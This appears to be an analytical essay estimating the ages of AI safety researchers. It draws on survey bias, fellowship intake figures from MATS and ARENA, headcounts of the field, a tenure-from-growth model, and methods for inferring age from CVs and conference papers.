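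where *r* is the correlation between a person's age and their chance of responding, *s* is the standard deviation of those chances, *p* is their average, and *σ* is the standard deviation of ages. In the example, the correlation is −0.625 if ages across the field have a standard deviation of 8, and *s* is half of *p*. The error is therefore −0.625 × 0.5 × 8 = −2.5 years. The number of respondents doesn't appear in the formula. Recruiting more people helps only if it makes the chances of responding more equal, for example by reaching researchers who don't use the forums.

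The length of AE Studio's survey and its publicity on LessWrong and in AI Safety Camp's Slack probably made the sample too young. About 18% of respondents, or roughly 22 people, said they led or helped to lead an alignment organisation. That seems a lot and may have made the sample older, though some of those organisations may have been very small. On balance the sample was more likely too young than too old, but nobody has measured how the chance of responding varied with age, so the size of the error is unknown.

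When a survey invites people by name, its organisers can count who didn't answer and, if they know something about those people, check how they differ from those who did. Open Philanthropy, a large grant-making organisation, invited people this way in 2020, when it surveyed about 200 people, most of them involved or interested in work on the long-term future. However, the invitation list itself may favour people the organisers already know.

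A sample can be unrepresentative even when its response rate is known. Field emailed 1,090 people and about one in ten replied. If the people who didn't reply were three years older on average than those who did, the respondents' mean age would be 2.7 years too low (0.9 × 3). A smaller survey with a higher response rate could be more accurate. If sixty people were drawn at random from a complete list of safety researchers and nearly all of them answered, their mean age would have a margin of error of about two years and little selection error, but nobody seems to have such a list.

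## Ages in fellowships and training programmes

Fellowship organisers have a complete list of the people they admitted, so they can report ages without depending on who answers a survey. The clearest figure is from MATS, whose median fellow is 27. Its co-executive director, Ryan Kidd, gave that number in a January 2026 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, titled *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*. ARENA, a training course in London, has published the ages of the youngest and oldest members of one cohort. Most of the other figures from these two programmes cover degrees and previous jobs, which are poor guides to age.

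### The median MATS fellow

The podcast's host, Nathan Labenz, asked whether people straight out of university could get into AI safety or whether it took a doctorate or years of work. Kidd answered that the median fellow was 27 and that the ages had a long tail. The youngest was 18, since MATS can't take minors, and the oldest was "like 55, 60". About 20% of fellows had no bachelor's degree, and about 15% already had a PhD. He called those without a bachelor's degree undergraduates, then added that some may never have applied for a degree.

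Kidd gave these figures in conversation and showed no dataset. He didn't say whether the median described the latest cohort or all 446 people who had been fellows by then. The transcript is automatic and has obvious errors. MATS often appears as "maths", and the oldest person is in the "last code", which is probably "last cohort". The next sentence is about people "applying", so this person, aged 55 or 60, may have been an applicant who never became a fellow. The Future of Life Institute's podcast carries the same interview, so it isn't a second source.

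The median is more reliable than the maximum because it barely depends on the oldest person's age. Kidd runs the programme and stated the median without hedging, but the figure comes from a single remark.

The median age of 27 is for fellows at intake, so former fellows are now older. A fellow who was 27 in the summer of 2022 is about 31 in 2026, and MATS (2026) reports that about 80% of its alumni now work directly in AI safety or security.

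These people also did not necessarily start in AI safety at 27. MATS asked its Winter 2023–24 fellows what they would have done without the programme. About 24% said they might have done independent alignment research without a mentor, and 13% said they might have done it with one (they could choose more than one answer). Some of them had probably been in the field for a while. Kidd advises applicants to try other programmes first and compares MATS to a postdoctoral position.

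### Is the distribution log-normal?

Kidd described the ages as "somewhat like" a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the values follow a bell curve. Such a distribution is symmetrical in ratios, so if the median is 27, as many people are older than 40.5 (27 × 1.5) as are younger than 18 (27 ÷ 1.5). A plain log-normal with a few fellows in their forties must therefore also have a few under 18, but MATS doesn't admit anyone that young.

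A hypothetical cohort of 120 fellows, with a median age of 27 and an oldest fellow of 57, illustrates the size of the mismatch. The cohort size matches the roughly 120 offers that MATS (2026) made for the summer of 2026, and both ages come from Kidd's remarks, but the calculation does not describe real fellows.

The largest of 120 values drawn from a bell curve lies more than 2.53 standard deviations above the mean about half the time. If the oldest fellow is at that point, the standard deviation of the logarithm of age is

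ln(57 ÷ 27) ÷ 2.53 ≈ 0.30.

Age 18 is then ln(27 ÷ 18) ÷ 0.30 ≈ 1.35 standard deviations below the median. About 9% of the cohort, or ten people, would be under 18, and the youngest would typically be 13.

A log-normal that starts at 17 does much better. Here the logarithm of the years since a person's 17th birthday follows the bell curve. The median is 10 years and the maximum is 40, so the standard deviation is ln(40 ÷ 10) ÷ 2.53 ≈ 0.55, and the mean age is

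17 + 10 × e^(0.55² ÷ 2) ≈ 28.6 years.

Half of the fellows would be between about 24 and 31, and about eight people (6–7%) would be over 40. The youngest would typically be 19, close to the real minimum of 18. The youngest fifth would be under about 23, which fits fairly well with Kidd's figure of 20% without a bachelor's degree, since many people finish one at 21 or 22. Starting at 16 instead of 17 gives almost the same mean.

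If the 55- or 60-year-old was only an applicant and the oldest fellow was 45, the mean age would be 27.9, and only two or three fellows would be over 40. The mean is within two years of the median in both versions, so the uncertainty about the oldest person has little effect on estimates of the typical fellow's age, but it has a large effect on estimates of how many people join the field in their forties and fifties.

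### Degrees instead of ages

MATS describes its fellows by education in its written reports. Of the 63 fellows in Winter 2023–24, 38% held or were studying for a bachelor's as their highest degree, 30% a master's and 28% a PhD, while 3% had never been to college.

Other percentages in the same report make it possible to separate them. About 48% of the scholars were studying for a degree, 17% had a master's as their highest qualification and 10% had a PhD. If the 17% with a master's doesn't include doctoral students, then 18% of the scholars were doctoral students (28 − 10) and 13% were master's students (30 − 17). That leaves 17% as undergraduates (48 − 18 − 13). Adding the 3% who had no college education brings the share without a bachelor's degree to about 20%.

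Kidd gave the same share two years later. The match suggests that his other figures were not far off, though it doesn't confirm the median age. The share can also vary between cohorts. Of the 60 MATS scholars in the summer of 2023, 12% had no bachelor's degree and 13% had a PhD.

In 2024, MATS also surveyed alumni of its first four programmes and received 72 responses, a rate of 46%. The highest degree was a bachelor's for 40% of respondents, a master's for 40% and a PhD for 20%. These figures leave no respondents without a degree, although about seven of the summer 2023 scholars had none when they took part. Those scholars may have graduated since then or may not have responded. The share of PhDs may be larger because some alumni finished doctorates after leaving MATS, or because those with doctorates were more willing to respond.

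Data on applicants' education are available for five later cohorts. The table in MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* shows the share at bachelor's level falling from 44% in the sixth cohort to 35% in the ninth, while the share at doctoral level rose from 20% to 28%. The text below the table states the opposite, that applicants are becoming less formally credentialed. In the tenth cohort the doctoral share drops to 8%, but that cohort's percentages add up to only 75%, and the missing 25% may well include many applicants with doctorates. Anyone using the doctoral share to track age would conclude that applicants got older from the sixth cohort to the ninth and much younger in the tenth, but the second change could be an artefact of the data.

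Even clean figures on education would be a weak guide to age, because a degree sets only a rough minimum. Few people finish a PhD before 25, but someone who has one may be 28 or 58. Degrees also take longer in some countries than in others, and about half of MATS fellows are international.

The next table shows two invented cohorts of ten fellows with identical qualifications.

| Highest degree held | Ages in cohort A | Ages in cohort B |
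|---|---|---|
| None | 19, 20 | 21, 34 |
| Bachelor's | 22, 23, 23, 24 | 27, 31, 36, 45 |
| Master's | 24, 25 | 29, 38 |
| PhD | 27, 28 | 33, 41 |
| Mean age | 23.5 | 33.5 |

These cohorts would look identical in a report on education, although their mean ages are ten years apart. Most of the ambiguity about age comes from people who have left education. A current undergraduate is usually 18 to 22, but a person with a bachelor's degree and a job could be almost any working age. Just over half of the MATS scholars in Winter 2023–24 were not students.

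### ARENA and TARA

ARENA teaches machine learning skills to people who want to do technical AI safety work. Its full-time course lasts five weeks, with the first week optional, and takes place at the London Initiative for Safe AI, a shared workspace. According to ARENA's impact report, the 27 participants in the September 2025 cohort, ARENA 6.0, ranged from an 18-year-old university student to a 53-year-old with experience in software development, management consulting and academia.

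An age range gives almost no information about the middle of a group. In a cohort of 27 whose youngest member is 18 and oldest is 53, the mean could be anywhere from 19.3 to 51.7. ARENA's range is at least compatible with Kidd's description of MATS. In the illustration that starts at 17, a cohort of 27 would include someone aged 53 or over about a quarter of the time.

Some participants in ARENA 6.0 were younger than the organisers had come to expect. The cohort had four undergraduates, compared with one in the previous cohort, and the organisers saw this as part of a trend towards skilled younger applicants. ARENA describes the 26 people who completed ARENA 8.0, in May and June 2026, as its most academically senior cohort to date. Twelve held or were pursuing a PhD, and only two were full-time undergraduate or master's students, compared with seven in ARENA 6.0. With fewer than 30 people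 in a cohort, a few admissions can create or reverse an apparent trend.

ARENA 8.0 also shows why degrees are an unreliable guide to age. Its participants had more academic seniority and less professional software engineering experience than those in ARENA 7.0, but ARENA describes the age distribution as "broadly similar". Replacing a 28-year-old engineer with a 28-year-old doctoral student, for example, would raise academic seniority and lower engineering experience without changing the age distribution.

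Years of work experience imply a minimum age, as a degree does. An earlier ARENA cohort had 33 participants, ten of whom had worked as software engineers at top companies for more than four years. If they started at about 22, they were at least 26. The later reports count engineers with more than one year of experience, which implies a minimum age of about 23. ARENA 6.0 had six and ARENA 8.0 had four. Because the thresholds differ, the three numbers don't show whether experienced engineers became rarer.

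The Technical Alignment Research Accelerator (TARA) is a part-time course based on ARENA's materials. TARA's *Widening AI Safety's Talent Pipeline* describes a first cohort of 21 people in Sydney and Melbourne, who met on Saturdays for 14 weeks in 2025. They ranged from students to full-time software engineers and academic researchers, but the report gives no ages.

| Programme | Participants | Figures on age, education or experience |
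|---|---|---|
| MATS, Summer 2023 | 60 | 12% without a bachelor's degree; 13% with a PhD |
| MATS, Winter 2023–24 | 63 | About 20% without a bachelor's degree (inferred); 10% with a PhD |
| MATS, Kidd's interview | Cohort not stated | Median age 27; youngest 18; oldest about 55 to 60; about 20% without a bachelor's degree; about 15% with a PhD |
| ARENA 4.0 | 33 | Ten with over four years as software engineers; four with a PhD-level qualification or higher |
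| ARENA 6.0 | 27 | Ages 18 to 53; six with over one year as software engineers; seven with a PhD or pursuing one |
| ARENA 8.0 | 26 | Ages "broadly similar" to ARENA 7.0; four with over one year as software engineers; twelve with a PhD or pursuing one |
| TARA, 2025 | 21 | Occupations only |

Adding these cohorts together would count some people twice. Eight of ARENA 8.0's 26 participants were already in AI safety work or had come from fellowships, and many ARENA participants hope to join programmes such as MATS. ARENA and MATS also admit people at different stages. Six participants had confirmed full-time positions in AI safety or alignment at the end of ARENA 8.0, so most of the cohort were still trying to become AI safety researchers.

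MATS and ARENA are only two of many programmes. Kidd also mentioned Pivotal, ERA, LASR Labs, SPAR, Astra and the Anthropic Fellows Program, any of which could have an older or younger intake. SPAR, for example, runs remotely, so its participants don't have to move. Age data from programmes for mid-career professionals, such as Successif, would be especially useful, since their participants are probably among the people least likely to apply for a residential fellowship.

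### Who can accept a place

The terms of a fellowship affect who applies. MATS's summer 2026 programme lasted 12 weeks, and about three-quarters of fellows usually continue into an extension of 6 to 12 months. Fellows, most of them in Berkeley or London, share an office, meals and housing. A 23-year-old who has just graduated can usually arrange this more easily than a 43-year-old with a mortgage and children at school.

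MATS strongly encourages people to come in person but considers remote participation case by case, for reasons such as family obligations. In Winter 2023–24, only five of the 63 scholars took part entirely remotely. Kidd told the podcast Into AI Safety that moving to the San Francisco Bay Area is very expensive and that not everyone can afford it. TARA's organisers designed their Saturday course for people who can't put their careers or studies on hold, or leave their families for months. They evidently believed that residential programmes were missing such people, but without ages for their own cohort, they can't show that those people are older.

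Money probably has a similar effect. MATS offers $5,000 a month plus housing, meals and travel for its ten-week programme in autumn 2026, so a fellow receives about $11,500 in cash. An engineer on $150,000 a year taking ten weeks of unpaid leave would give up about $29,000, while a student with no job to leave would gain the whole stipend. Salaries tend to rise with experience, so the cost of taking part usually rises with age, though older people may have enough savings not to mind it.

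Before cutting its stipend from $40 to $30 an hour for Winter 2023–24, MATS asked alumni for the lowest stipend at which they would have taken part. The average answer was $13.50 an hour, and 35% said they would have taken part unpaid. MATS notes that these answers have survivorship bias, because anyone who found the stipend too low never became an alumnus. It had heard of one person who decided not to apply because of the stipend. If older professionals are more likely to make the same decision, a survey of alumni would not show it.

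Older people can still attend. About 21% of the Winter 2023–24 scholars said they might otherwise have spent the winter working at a technology company outside alignment, so a good number had careers to interrupt. ARENA is full-time, but its participants still included the 53-year-old and the engineers with more than four years of experience.

Guesses based on a programme's terms can also be wrong. Students made up 30% of MATS scholars in the summer of 2023 and 48% the following winter, even though a summer fellowship might seem more likely to attract students than one held during the academic year.

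Some entry requirements work against the youngest applicants. Kidd recommends having a finished piece of research and a reference from someone mentors trust, and both take time to acquire. In MATS's analysis of its own selection process, a reference from an AI safety organisation predicted selection more strongly than any other type of reference. These requirements may be part of why the median fellow is 27 rather than 22. For comparison, respondents to the EA Survey, who are mostly different people, first got involved in effective altruism at a median age of 24.

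Comparing the ages of applicants and fellows would show whether admission favours one age group. MATS had about 2,200 applications for about 120 places in the summer of 2026, so even a small preference would have a visible effect. For example, if 1,400 applicants were under 30 and 800 were older, accepting 6% of the younger group and 4.5% of the older group would admit 84 younger fellows and 36 older ones. People under 30 would then be 64% of the applicants and 70% of the fellows. MATS's *Did demographic outcomes change across cohorts?* makes this comparison for gender and race, but not for age. An age comparison would still leave out people who never applied because they couldn't leave a job or a family.

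Fellowship figures also leave out people who enter AI safety without a fellowship, such as a professor who turns her laboratory towards safety or an experienced engineer whom an AI company hires directly onto its safety team. Many people who enter a field at a senior level have already had a career elsewhere. The figures leave out mentors too. Each MATS cohort has about 120 fellows and about 100 mentors, and the median age of 27 covers only the fellows. Mentors are established researchers, but some are former fellows, such as Jesse Hoogland of the research organisation Timaeus, so they are not necessarily much older.

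The size of the resulting error depends on how many people take each route. If 60 of every 100 new researchers came through fellowships, with a mean age of 28.6, and employers hired the other 40 directly, with a mean age of 36, the mean for all new researchers would be

0.6 × 28.6 + 0.4 × 36 ≈ 31.6 years.

That is three years older than the fellows alone. If only 10 in 100 were direct hires, the difference would be less than a year. The shares and the age of 36 are invented. MATS's alumni figures and ARENA's reports don't contain the real ones, because both programmes count only their own participants.

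## Counts of the field, and what its growth implies about age

The closest thing to a census of AI safety is a pair of headcounts by Stephen McAleese. He estimated that the field had about 300 technical and 100 non-technical full-time equivalents (FTEs) in 2022, and about 600 technical and 500 non-technical FTEs in September 2025. An FTE is one full-time worker, or several part-time workers whose hours add up to one full-time job. McAleese counted staff by organisation and did not record their ages. His totals are still indirect evidence about age, because a field that doubles in three years must consist largely of people who joined recently.

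### How McAleese counted

For 2022, McAleese listed organisations that worked on reducing existential risk from advanced AI and estimated how many people at each did so full time, with a lower and an upper bound. His most reliable source was an organisation's own list of researchers. Where he had no list, he asked people who worked there, counted the names on its publications or looked at LinkedIn. His estimates added up to 277 people in technical work (range 99 to 558) and 86 in non-technical work (range 41 to 203).

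Eighty of the 277 technical researchers worked at none of the listed organisations. McAleese found them by looking up everyone who had posted on the Alignment Forum, a site for technical discussion, in roughly the previous six months. They included independent researchers, graduate students and people on programmes such as MATS.

For 2025, McAleese searched for organisations with Google and Gemini Deep Research, an AI research tool, and then visited their websites. He estimated each organisation's FTEs after looking at its team page, LinkedIn presence and publications, and he describes each estimate as an intuitive guess. The technical list has 70 entries, including a few for groups that have closed, and his published totals for active technical FTEs range from 604 to 620. Apart Research appears twice, with 10 FTEs in one row and 40 in the other, which McAleese called a mistake when a reader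 pointed it out.

The two technical totals are not fully comparable, because the 2025 list names only a couple of individual researchers and has no equivalent of the 80 people from the Alignment Forum. Without those 80, the 2022 total is 197, and the number of technical FTEs at listed organisations roughly tripled by 2025. But thirteen entries in the 2025 list, with 96 FTEs between them, date from before 2022 and have no row of their own in the earlier table. The largest are MATS, the Stanford Center for AI Safety and Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley. McAleese included MATS participants among the 80, and some people from the other groups may have been there too, but others were probably in the field in 2022 and were not counted.

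The non-technical totals are even harder to compare. McAleese's 2022 count covered research on governance, policy and the field itself, while the 2025 list also includes advocacy. Nine of its entries, with 79 of the 489 FTEs, are advocacy groups such as Pause AI and ControlAI. The largest entry, with 50 FTEs, is the European AI Office, a regulator. McAleese had put the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at 25 FTEs, but a member of the centre guessed that only about a quarter of its work was relevant. The number of governance researchers has surely grown since 2022, but probably not fivefold.

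### Who is missing from the lists

An academic who works on technical safety told McAleese that his total counted people at AI safety organisations and missed many others who do safety research at institutions that don't use the label, especially universities. McAleese agreed. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket*, which uses a broader definition of safety, finds that Google, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford produce the most safety articles and that Tsinghua University comes fifth. McAleese's technical list has no entry for Tsinghua and only one for a group at any Chinese university.

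His figures for the large AI companies also look low. He put 40 technical FTEs at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI, plus 10 governance FTEs at each of the last two, for a total of 105. The Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson published a higher count in March 2026. The companies had declined to give her staff numbers, so she turned to Glass.ai, a London firm that searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles. Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, a syndicated copy of her column, reports 373 full-time safety staff at those three companies and xAI, including 119 at Anthropic.

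Glass.ai counted more kinds of work than McAleese did. Its total includes people who keep AI tools secure, participants in bug bounty schemes and fellows on temporary contracts. Even so, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all said the estimates were too low, though none offered a better one. Replacing McAleese's 105 with Glass.ai's 373 would raise his overall total from about 1,100 to nearly 1,400. Olson's column does not report ages.

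80,000 Hours made an earlier estimate of about 400 FTEs in late 2022, with a 90% confidence interval of 200 to 1,000. It averaged three methods. One used AI Watch, a database of people and organisations in the field, and gave 196 technical FTEs. Another adapted McAleese's figures and gave 267, so the final estimate is not independent of his. The third tried to include relevant work across academia and gave 580. If 580 is closer to the truth, McAleese's list missed more than half of the technical researchers of 2022.

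There seems to be no 2026 edition of McAleese's count. A spring 2026 review of the field's hiring needs listed a reliable headcount among the information still missing.

These omissions could make the listed researchers either younger or older than the field. University groups contain doctoral students as well as professors. Company teams may have more people with long careers, but nobody has published their ages.

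Counting FTEs can also affect an average age, because part-time researchers get less weight. Suppose ten 30-year-olds work full time on safety and ten 50-year-old professors each spend a fifth of their time on it. The mean age of the 20 people is 40, which is what a survey would normally report. But the professors add up to only two FTEs, so the mean weighted by FTE is (10 × 30 + 2 × 50) ÷ 12 ≈ 33.

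### From growth to tenure

If McAleese's two counts are comparable, at least half of the technical FTEs of 2025 were added after 2022. At most 300 of the 600 could have been there already, and another newcomer had to replace anyone who left. For technical and non-technical work together, at least 700 of the 1,100 FTEs, or 64%, were added after 2022.

The ages of the organisations also suggest that many people were new to the field. About 40% of the technical FTEs in the 2025 list were at organisations that opened in 2023 or later, so those people had been in their current jobs for less than three years. Some had moved from older safety organisations, and the older organisations had also hired newcomers, so this share doesn't directly measure how many people were new to the field.

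A simple model can estimate average tenure from the field's growth rate. This is an illustration with assumed inputs, not a published estimate. Suppose the field has *N* members, has always grown at a steady annual rate *r*, and loses members at an annual rate *d* that doesn't depend on their age or tenure. It must then take in (*r* + *d*) × *N* people a year.

The field was smaller *a* years ago by a factor of e^(−*ra*), and so was its intake. Only a fraction e^(−*da*) of the people who joined then are still members. Multiplying the original intake by that fraction and dividing by *N* gives the distribution of tenure among today's members:

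(*r* + *d*) × e^(−(*r* + *d*)*a*).

This is an exponential distribution, and its mean is

mean tenure = 1 ÷ (*r* + *d*).

Doubling in three years corresponds to a continuous growth rate of *r* = ln 2 ÷ 3 ≈ 0.23 per year. If nobody leaves, mean tenure is 1 ÷ 0.23 ≈ 4.3 years. If about 10% of members leave each year, the mean is 1 ÷ (0.23 + 0.10) ≈ 3.0 years. Departures shorten the average because newcomers replace people who would otherwise have built up long tenures. Median tenure is lower in both cases, at 3.0 and 2.1 years, because a few people have been in the field much longer than the rest.

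Nobody has measured what share of the field leaves each year, but 10% seems reasonable. About 80% of MATS alumni now work in the field. If alumni finished the programme two years ago on average, that is consistent with about 11% leaving each year. The real rate could be lower, since some of the other 20% may never have taken a job in the field. It could also be higher, since MATS is selective and its alumni may find it easier than others to stay.

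### From tenure to age

If entry age has not changed over time, the mean age of everyone in the field is the mean entry age plus mean tenure. A plausible low value for mean entry age is 28, because the median MATS fellow is 27 and a tail of older fellows probably makes the mean a little higher. My high value of 33 is a guess that would fit a field that recruits many people from established careers.

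| Mean entry age | Mean age if 10% leave each year | Mean age if nobody leaves |
|---|---|---|
| 28 | 31.0 | 32.3 |
| 33 | 36.0 | 37.3 |

The model therefore gives a mean age of roughly 31 to 37. Most of that range comes from entry age, which the headcounts don't record. Changing the exit rate from zero to 10% moves the result by only 1.3 years.

The growth rate is also uncertain, mainly because McAleese may have missed a different proportion of the field in each year. If the proportion was the same, so that the true numbers of technical FTEs were, say, 600 in 2022 and 1,200 in 2025, the field would still have doubled and mean tenure would be unchanged. But if the true numbers were 400 and 600, growth would have been much slower and mean tenure correspondingly longer.

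| Assumption about technical FTEs | Growth rate *r* | Mean tenure if nobody leaves | Mean tenure if 10% leave each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 197 in 2022 and 604 in 2025 (listed organisations only) | 0.37 | 2.7 years | 2.1 years |
| 300 in 2022 and 600 in 2025 | 0.23 | 4.3 years | 3.0 years |
| 21% growth a year (McAleese's fitted curve) | 0.19 | 5.2 years | 3.4 years |
| 400 in 2022 and 600 in 2025 | 0.14 | 7.4 years | 4.3 years |

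With the same two entry ages, these assumptions widen the range for mean age to about 30 to 40. The fitted curve probably understates growth, because McAleese assumed that each organisation had always had its present number of staff. This gave him about 50 people in 2015. A reader who was around then remembered 30 at most, and McAleese accepted that his figure was too high.

One commenter noticed that McAleese's estimates for past years had risen between the two editions. The estimate of technical researchers in 2016, for example, rose from fewer than 50 to more than 100. The commenter suspected that McAleese tends to find people only after they have worked in the field for years, in which case the latest total could also be much too low. Part of the increase came from the change of method, since the first edition had assumed that each organisation grew steadily from its founding. But if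 the commenter is right, many of the people missing from the latest count are recent arrivals, and the field's average tenure is shorter than the counts suggest.

Growth hasn't been steady either. The 2025 data show a slow rise until about 2020 and a much faster one afterwards, so people in the field in 2022 may have had longer tenures than the model implies. If nobody leaves, the model gives them an average of 4.3 years in 2022. If the true figure was 7 years, they would have averaged 10 by 2025. Newcomers, who average 1.3 years, make up the other half of the field, so an error in the older half's tenure changes the overall mean by only half as much. Mean tenure in 2025 would then be about 5.7 years instead of 4.3.

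Adding mean tenure to the current entry age also gives the wrong mean age if entry age has changed. Suppose new members now join at 28 on average, and that this average has risen by 0.3 years a year, from 25 a decade ago. People with *a* years of tenure joined at 28 − 0.3*a* on average and are now 28 + 0.7*a*. With a mean tenure of 4.3 years, the field's mean age is 31.0 instead of 32.3. A rise in entry age is plausible, because EA Survey respondents who got involved recently were older at the time than earlier cohorts had been, though many of those respondents don't work on AI.

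Fast growth doesn't have to make a field young. If 100 machine learning researchers aged 40 move into a field of 600 people with a mean age of 32 and a mean tenure of 4.3 years, mean tenure falls to 3.7 years, while mean age rises to (600 × 32 + 100 × 40) ÷ 700 ≈ 33. A similar shift may already be happening, since MATS's interviews with hiring managers suggest that employers increasingly want people who can work without much supervision.

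However, the supply of new people is mostly junior, and it may be much larger than the model's figure. With 600 technical FTEs and a 10% exit rate, the field needs about 200 entrants a year to keep doubling every three years. The spring 2026 review of hiring projected that 2,000 to 2,500 people would finish research fellowships that year. They won't all become full-time researchers, and someone who completes two fellowships may be counted twice. But if a quarter of them found research jobs, intake would be two or three times the model's figure. The field's average tenure would drop quickly, and its average age probably would too.

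### Conference papers as a starting list

A census of ages needs a list of people. McAleese's tables list only organisations, but published papers give their authors' names. In 2026, a team with a grant from BlueDot, an organisation that runs AI safety courses, used a language model to classify all 55,794 papers accepted at the main machine learning conferences (ICLR and ICML from 2019 to 2026, and NeurIPS from 2019 to 2025) by their titles and abstracts. The model labelled 2,328 papers, or 4.2%, as AI safety. It put work on fairness, truthfulness and general reliability in separate classes, so this definition is narrower than ETO's.

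The data and code are public, and each safety paper links to its page on OpenReview, where the conferences post submissions. Someone could list the authors, merge duplicate names, draw a random sample and estimate each person's age from their CV. If ages have a standard deviation of 8 years, the mean of a sample of 300 would have a margin of error of about 0.9 years, not counting errors in the age estimates.

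The sample would have to be drawn from people, not from the names on papers, because senior researchers appear on more papers. Suppose a 50-year-old professor writes one paper with each of five students, all aged 26. The ten names on those papers have a mean age of 38, but the mean age of the six people is 30.

A census like this would reach many researchers whom lists of safety organisations leave out. The team searched the text of the safety papers for links to safety organisations, training programmes and funders, and found them in only 150 (16%) of the 954 papers from 2026 that it could retrieve, compared with five of the nine papers from 2019. The team may have missed about a tenth of organisational affiliations, too few to change the result much. Most of the recent growth in conference papers has come from people outside the field's own institutions.

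The number of safety papers has also grown much faster than the number of staff. The three conferences accepted 48 safety papers in 2022 and 744 in 2025, more than 15 times as many, while McAleese's technical total doubled. Part of the increase came from growth in the conferences, which accepted about two and a half times as many papers on all subjects in 2025 as in 2022. Much of the rest may come from machine learning researchers who have taken up safety alongside other work. Many of them would be new to safety, whatever their age, and some wouldn't count as AI safety researchers, because safety isn't their main work.

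The biggest coverage gap would be governance. Only 26 of the 2,328 papers are about policy and governance, so a sample of 300 authors might include only three or four people who work on it. The conferences also exclude rejected and unsubmitted work, workshop papers, reports and blog posts, which make up much of the field's technical output. For example, only nine of the papers are about control, which is research on how to use AI systems safely even if they are trying to cause harm. The sample would also miss newcomers who haven't yet had a paper accepted, so its authors would tend to be older than the field's researchers overall.

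A broader database could fill some of these gaps. *i had claude read every ai safety paper since 2020* describes one that aims to cover every safety paper since that year, and its creator has been working on adding posts from LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. Forum posts would add independent researchers who never submit to conferences. But some of the Alignment Forum's most prominent authors write under pseudonyms, such as janus and nostalgebraist, and a census can't include details from their CVs unless their real names are known.

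## Ages worked out from staff pages and CVs

The usual age proxy, the year of a first degree, relies on the assumption that everyone graduated at 22:

estimated age = current year − year of first degree + 22.

This method doesn't require anyone to answer a questionnaire, so busy senior researchers are no harder to include than students. But it works only for people whose graduation dates can be found.

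### Interviews with 97 AI researchers

Gates (2022), in *Predicting researcher interest in AI alignment*, describes interviews with 97 AI researchers in February and March 2022 about risks from advanced AI. The AI Risk Discussions project later published the transcripts with a statistical analysis by Gates and Maheen Shermohammed. (The write-up is dated 1 February 2022, which must be wrong, because it covers replies that researchers sent five or six months after their interviews.)

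Gates took the researchers' details from Google Scholar, personal websites and LinkedIn, and did not ask their ages. The analysis uses the rule above to estimate ages for 95 of the 97. The estimates range from 19 to 56, with a mean of 31.4 and a median of 30.

The people Gates asked about risk were AI researchers, not AI safety researchers. Gates found 92 of them through papers submitted to the NeurIPS and ICML conferences in 2021, and the other five through recommendations. The analysts tagged only three as already working on alignment. At least 17 had interests such as robustness, privacy, fairness or interpretability, which fall within broad definitions of AI safety, but the analysis doesn't give their ages separately.

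Of the 97 people in the sample, 38 were studying for a PhD, five for a master's and two for a first degree. An estimated age of 19 in 2022 corresponds to graduating in 2025, so the analysts must have applied the rule to expected graduation dates as well as past ones.

The 541 AI researchers in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* gave their own ages, and their median was about 32 or 33. Gates's sample was younger, possibly because it included students. Random error could also explain part of the gap, since the mean age of 95 people has a margin of error of about 1.6 years if the standard deviation is 8 years. The estimation method may explain the rest.

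The estimates assume that the researchers finished their first degrees at 22, so a mean estimated age of 31.4 puts graduation 9.4 years earlier on average. The 81 who had begun a PhD had started it 8.3 years earlier on average. The two averages don't cover quite the same people, but they are consistent with most of them starting a doctorate about a year after graduating. This suggests that the dates contain few gross errors, but it doesn't test whether the researchers graduated at 22.

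It would be useful to know whether the AI researchers who take up safety work are younger than their colleagues. Gates found no clear link between age and sympathy for arguments about AI risk, although a larger survey by AI Impacts, a research group, suggested that early-career researchers were more concerned. Researchers who sympathize with the arguments also may not change fields. Of the 55 interviewees who discussed whether they would work on alignment, 13 were potentially interested.

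### Errors on one CV

The five CVs below could each belong to the same invented researcher, who was born in January 1988 and is 38 in the summer of 2026.

| Education | Date on the CV | Estimated age | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-year degree straight after school | First degree, 2010 | 38 | None |
| Three-year degree straight after school | First degree, 2009 | 39 | 1 year too old |
| Five-year degree straight after school | First degree, 2011 | 37 | 1 year too young |
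| Three-year degree, begun five years late | First degree, 2014 | 34 | 4 years too young |
| The same degree, then a master's | Only the master's, 2018 | 30 | 8 years too young |

People who took a short degree look older than they are, because they graduated before 22, and those who took a long one look younger. The error is usually no more than a year. Degrees normally take three years in England, and five-year first degrees used to be common in much of continental Europe. Only 27 of Gates's interviewees had taken their first degree in the United States, where four years is standard. Another 22 had studied in China or India, where four years is also usual for engineering.

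A late start causes a larger error. In the fourth version, the five years before university lower the estimate by five years and the short degree raises it by only one, so the estimate is four years too low.

In the last version, the date of her first degree is missing, and someone has mistakenly used the date of her master's instead. A more careful compiler might subtract two years from that date to allow for the master's, which gives an estimated age of 32. That is still six years too low, because the compiler doesn't know that she started late and worked for two years between degrees.

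The compiler could also leave her out, which avoids a wrong estimate of her age but removes a 38-year-old from the group. If people with missing dates tend to be older than the rest, the group's average will be too low.

### Do the errors cancel over a group?

The errors from degree length partly cancel, but late degrees still leave the estimated mean too low. For a group whose dates are all known, the error in the mean is simply

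22 − (mean age at which the group really graduated).

Suppose that 30 of 100 researchers graduated at 21, 50 at 22, 12 at 23 and 8 at 32. Their mean graduation age is 22.6, so an estimate that assumes everyone graduated at 22 makes their mean age 0.6 years too low. If 20 had graduated at 32 and only 38 at 22, the estimate would be 1.8 years too low.

If late graduates are a small part of the group, they affect the median less than they affect the tails. A count of researchers over 50 could miss several people who took their first degree at 30, because the rule would put them in their forties.

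Entering AI safety late does not in itself make the estimate wrong, because the calculation starts from a person's degree rather than their first job in the field. For example, it gives the right age for a lawyer who graduated at 22 and moved into AI governance at 40. The method therefore suits career changers better than counting years since a first paper.

Missing dates have little effect on the mean age in Gates's sample because only two researchers lacked them. Even if both were 60, the mean would rise only from 31.4 to 32.0.

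A small survey could correct much of the remaining error. Someone with estimates for 300 researchers could ask a random 50 of them how old they were when they graduated. If the average answer was 23.1, adding 1.1 years to the estimated mean would correct for the bias. If graduation ages had a standard deviation of 3 years, the correction would have a margin of error of about 0.8 years, provided nearly everyone replied.

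### What a staff page contains

Staff pages usually have too few dates for this method. The MATS website, for example, has biographies of about 70 staff. Most mention a degree or a previous job, but only three include the year of a completed degree, and a fourth has an expected graduation date.

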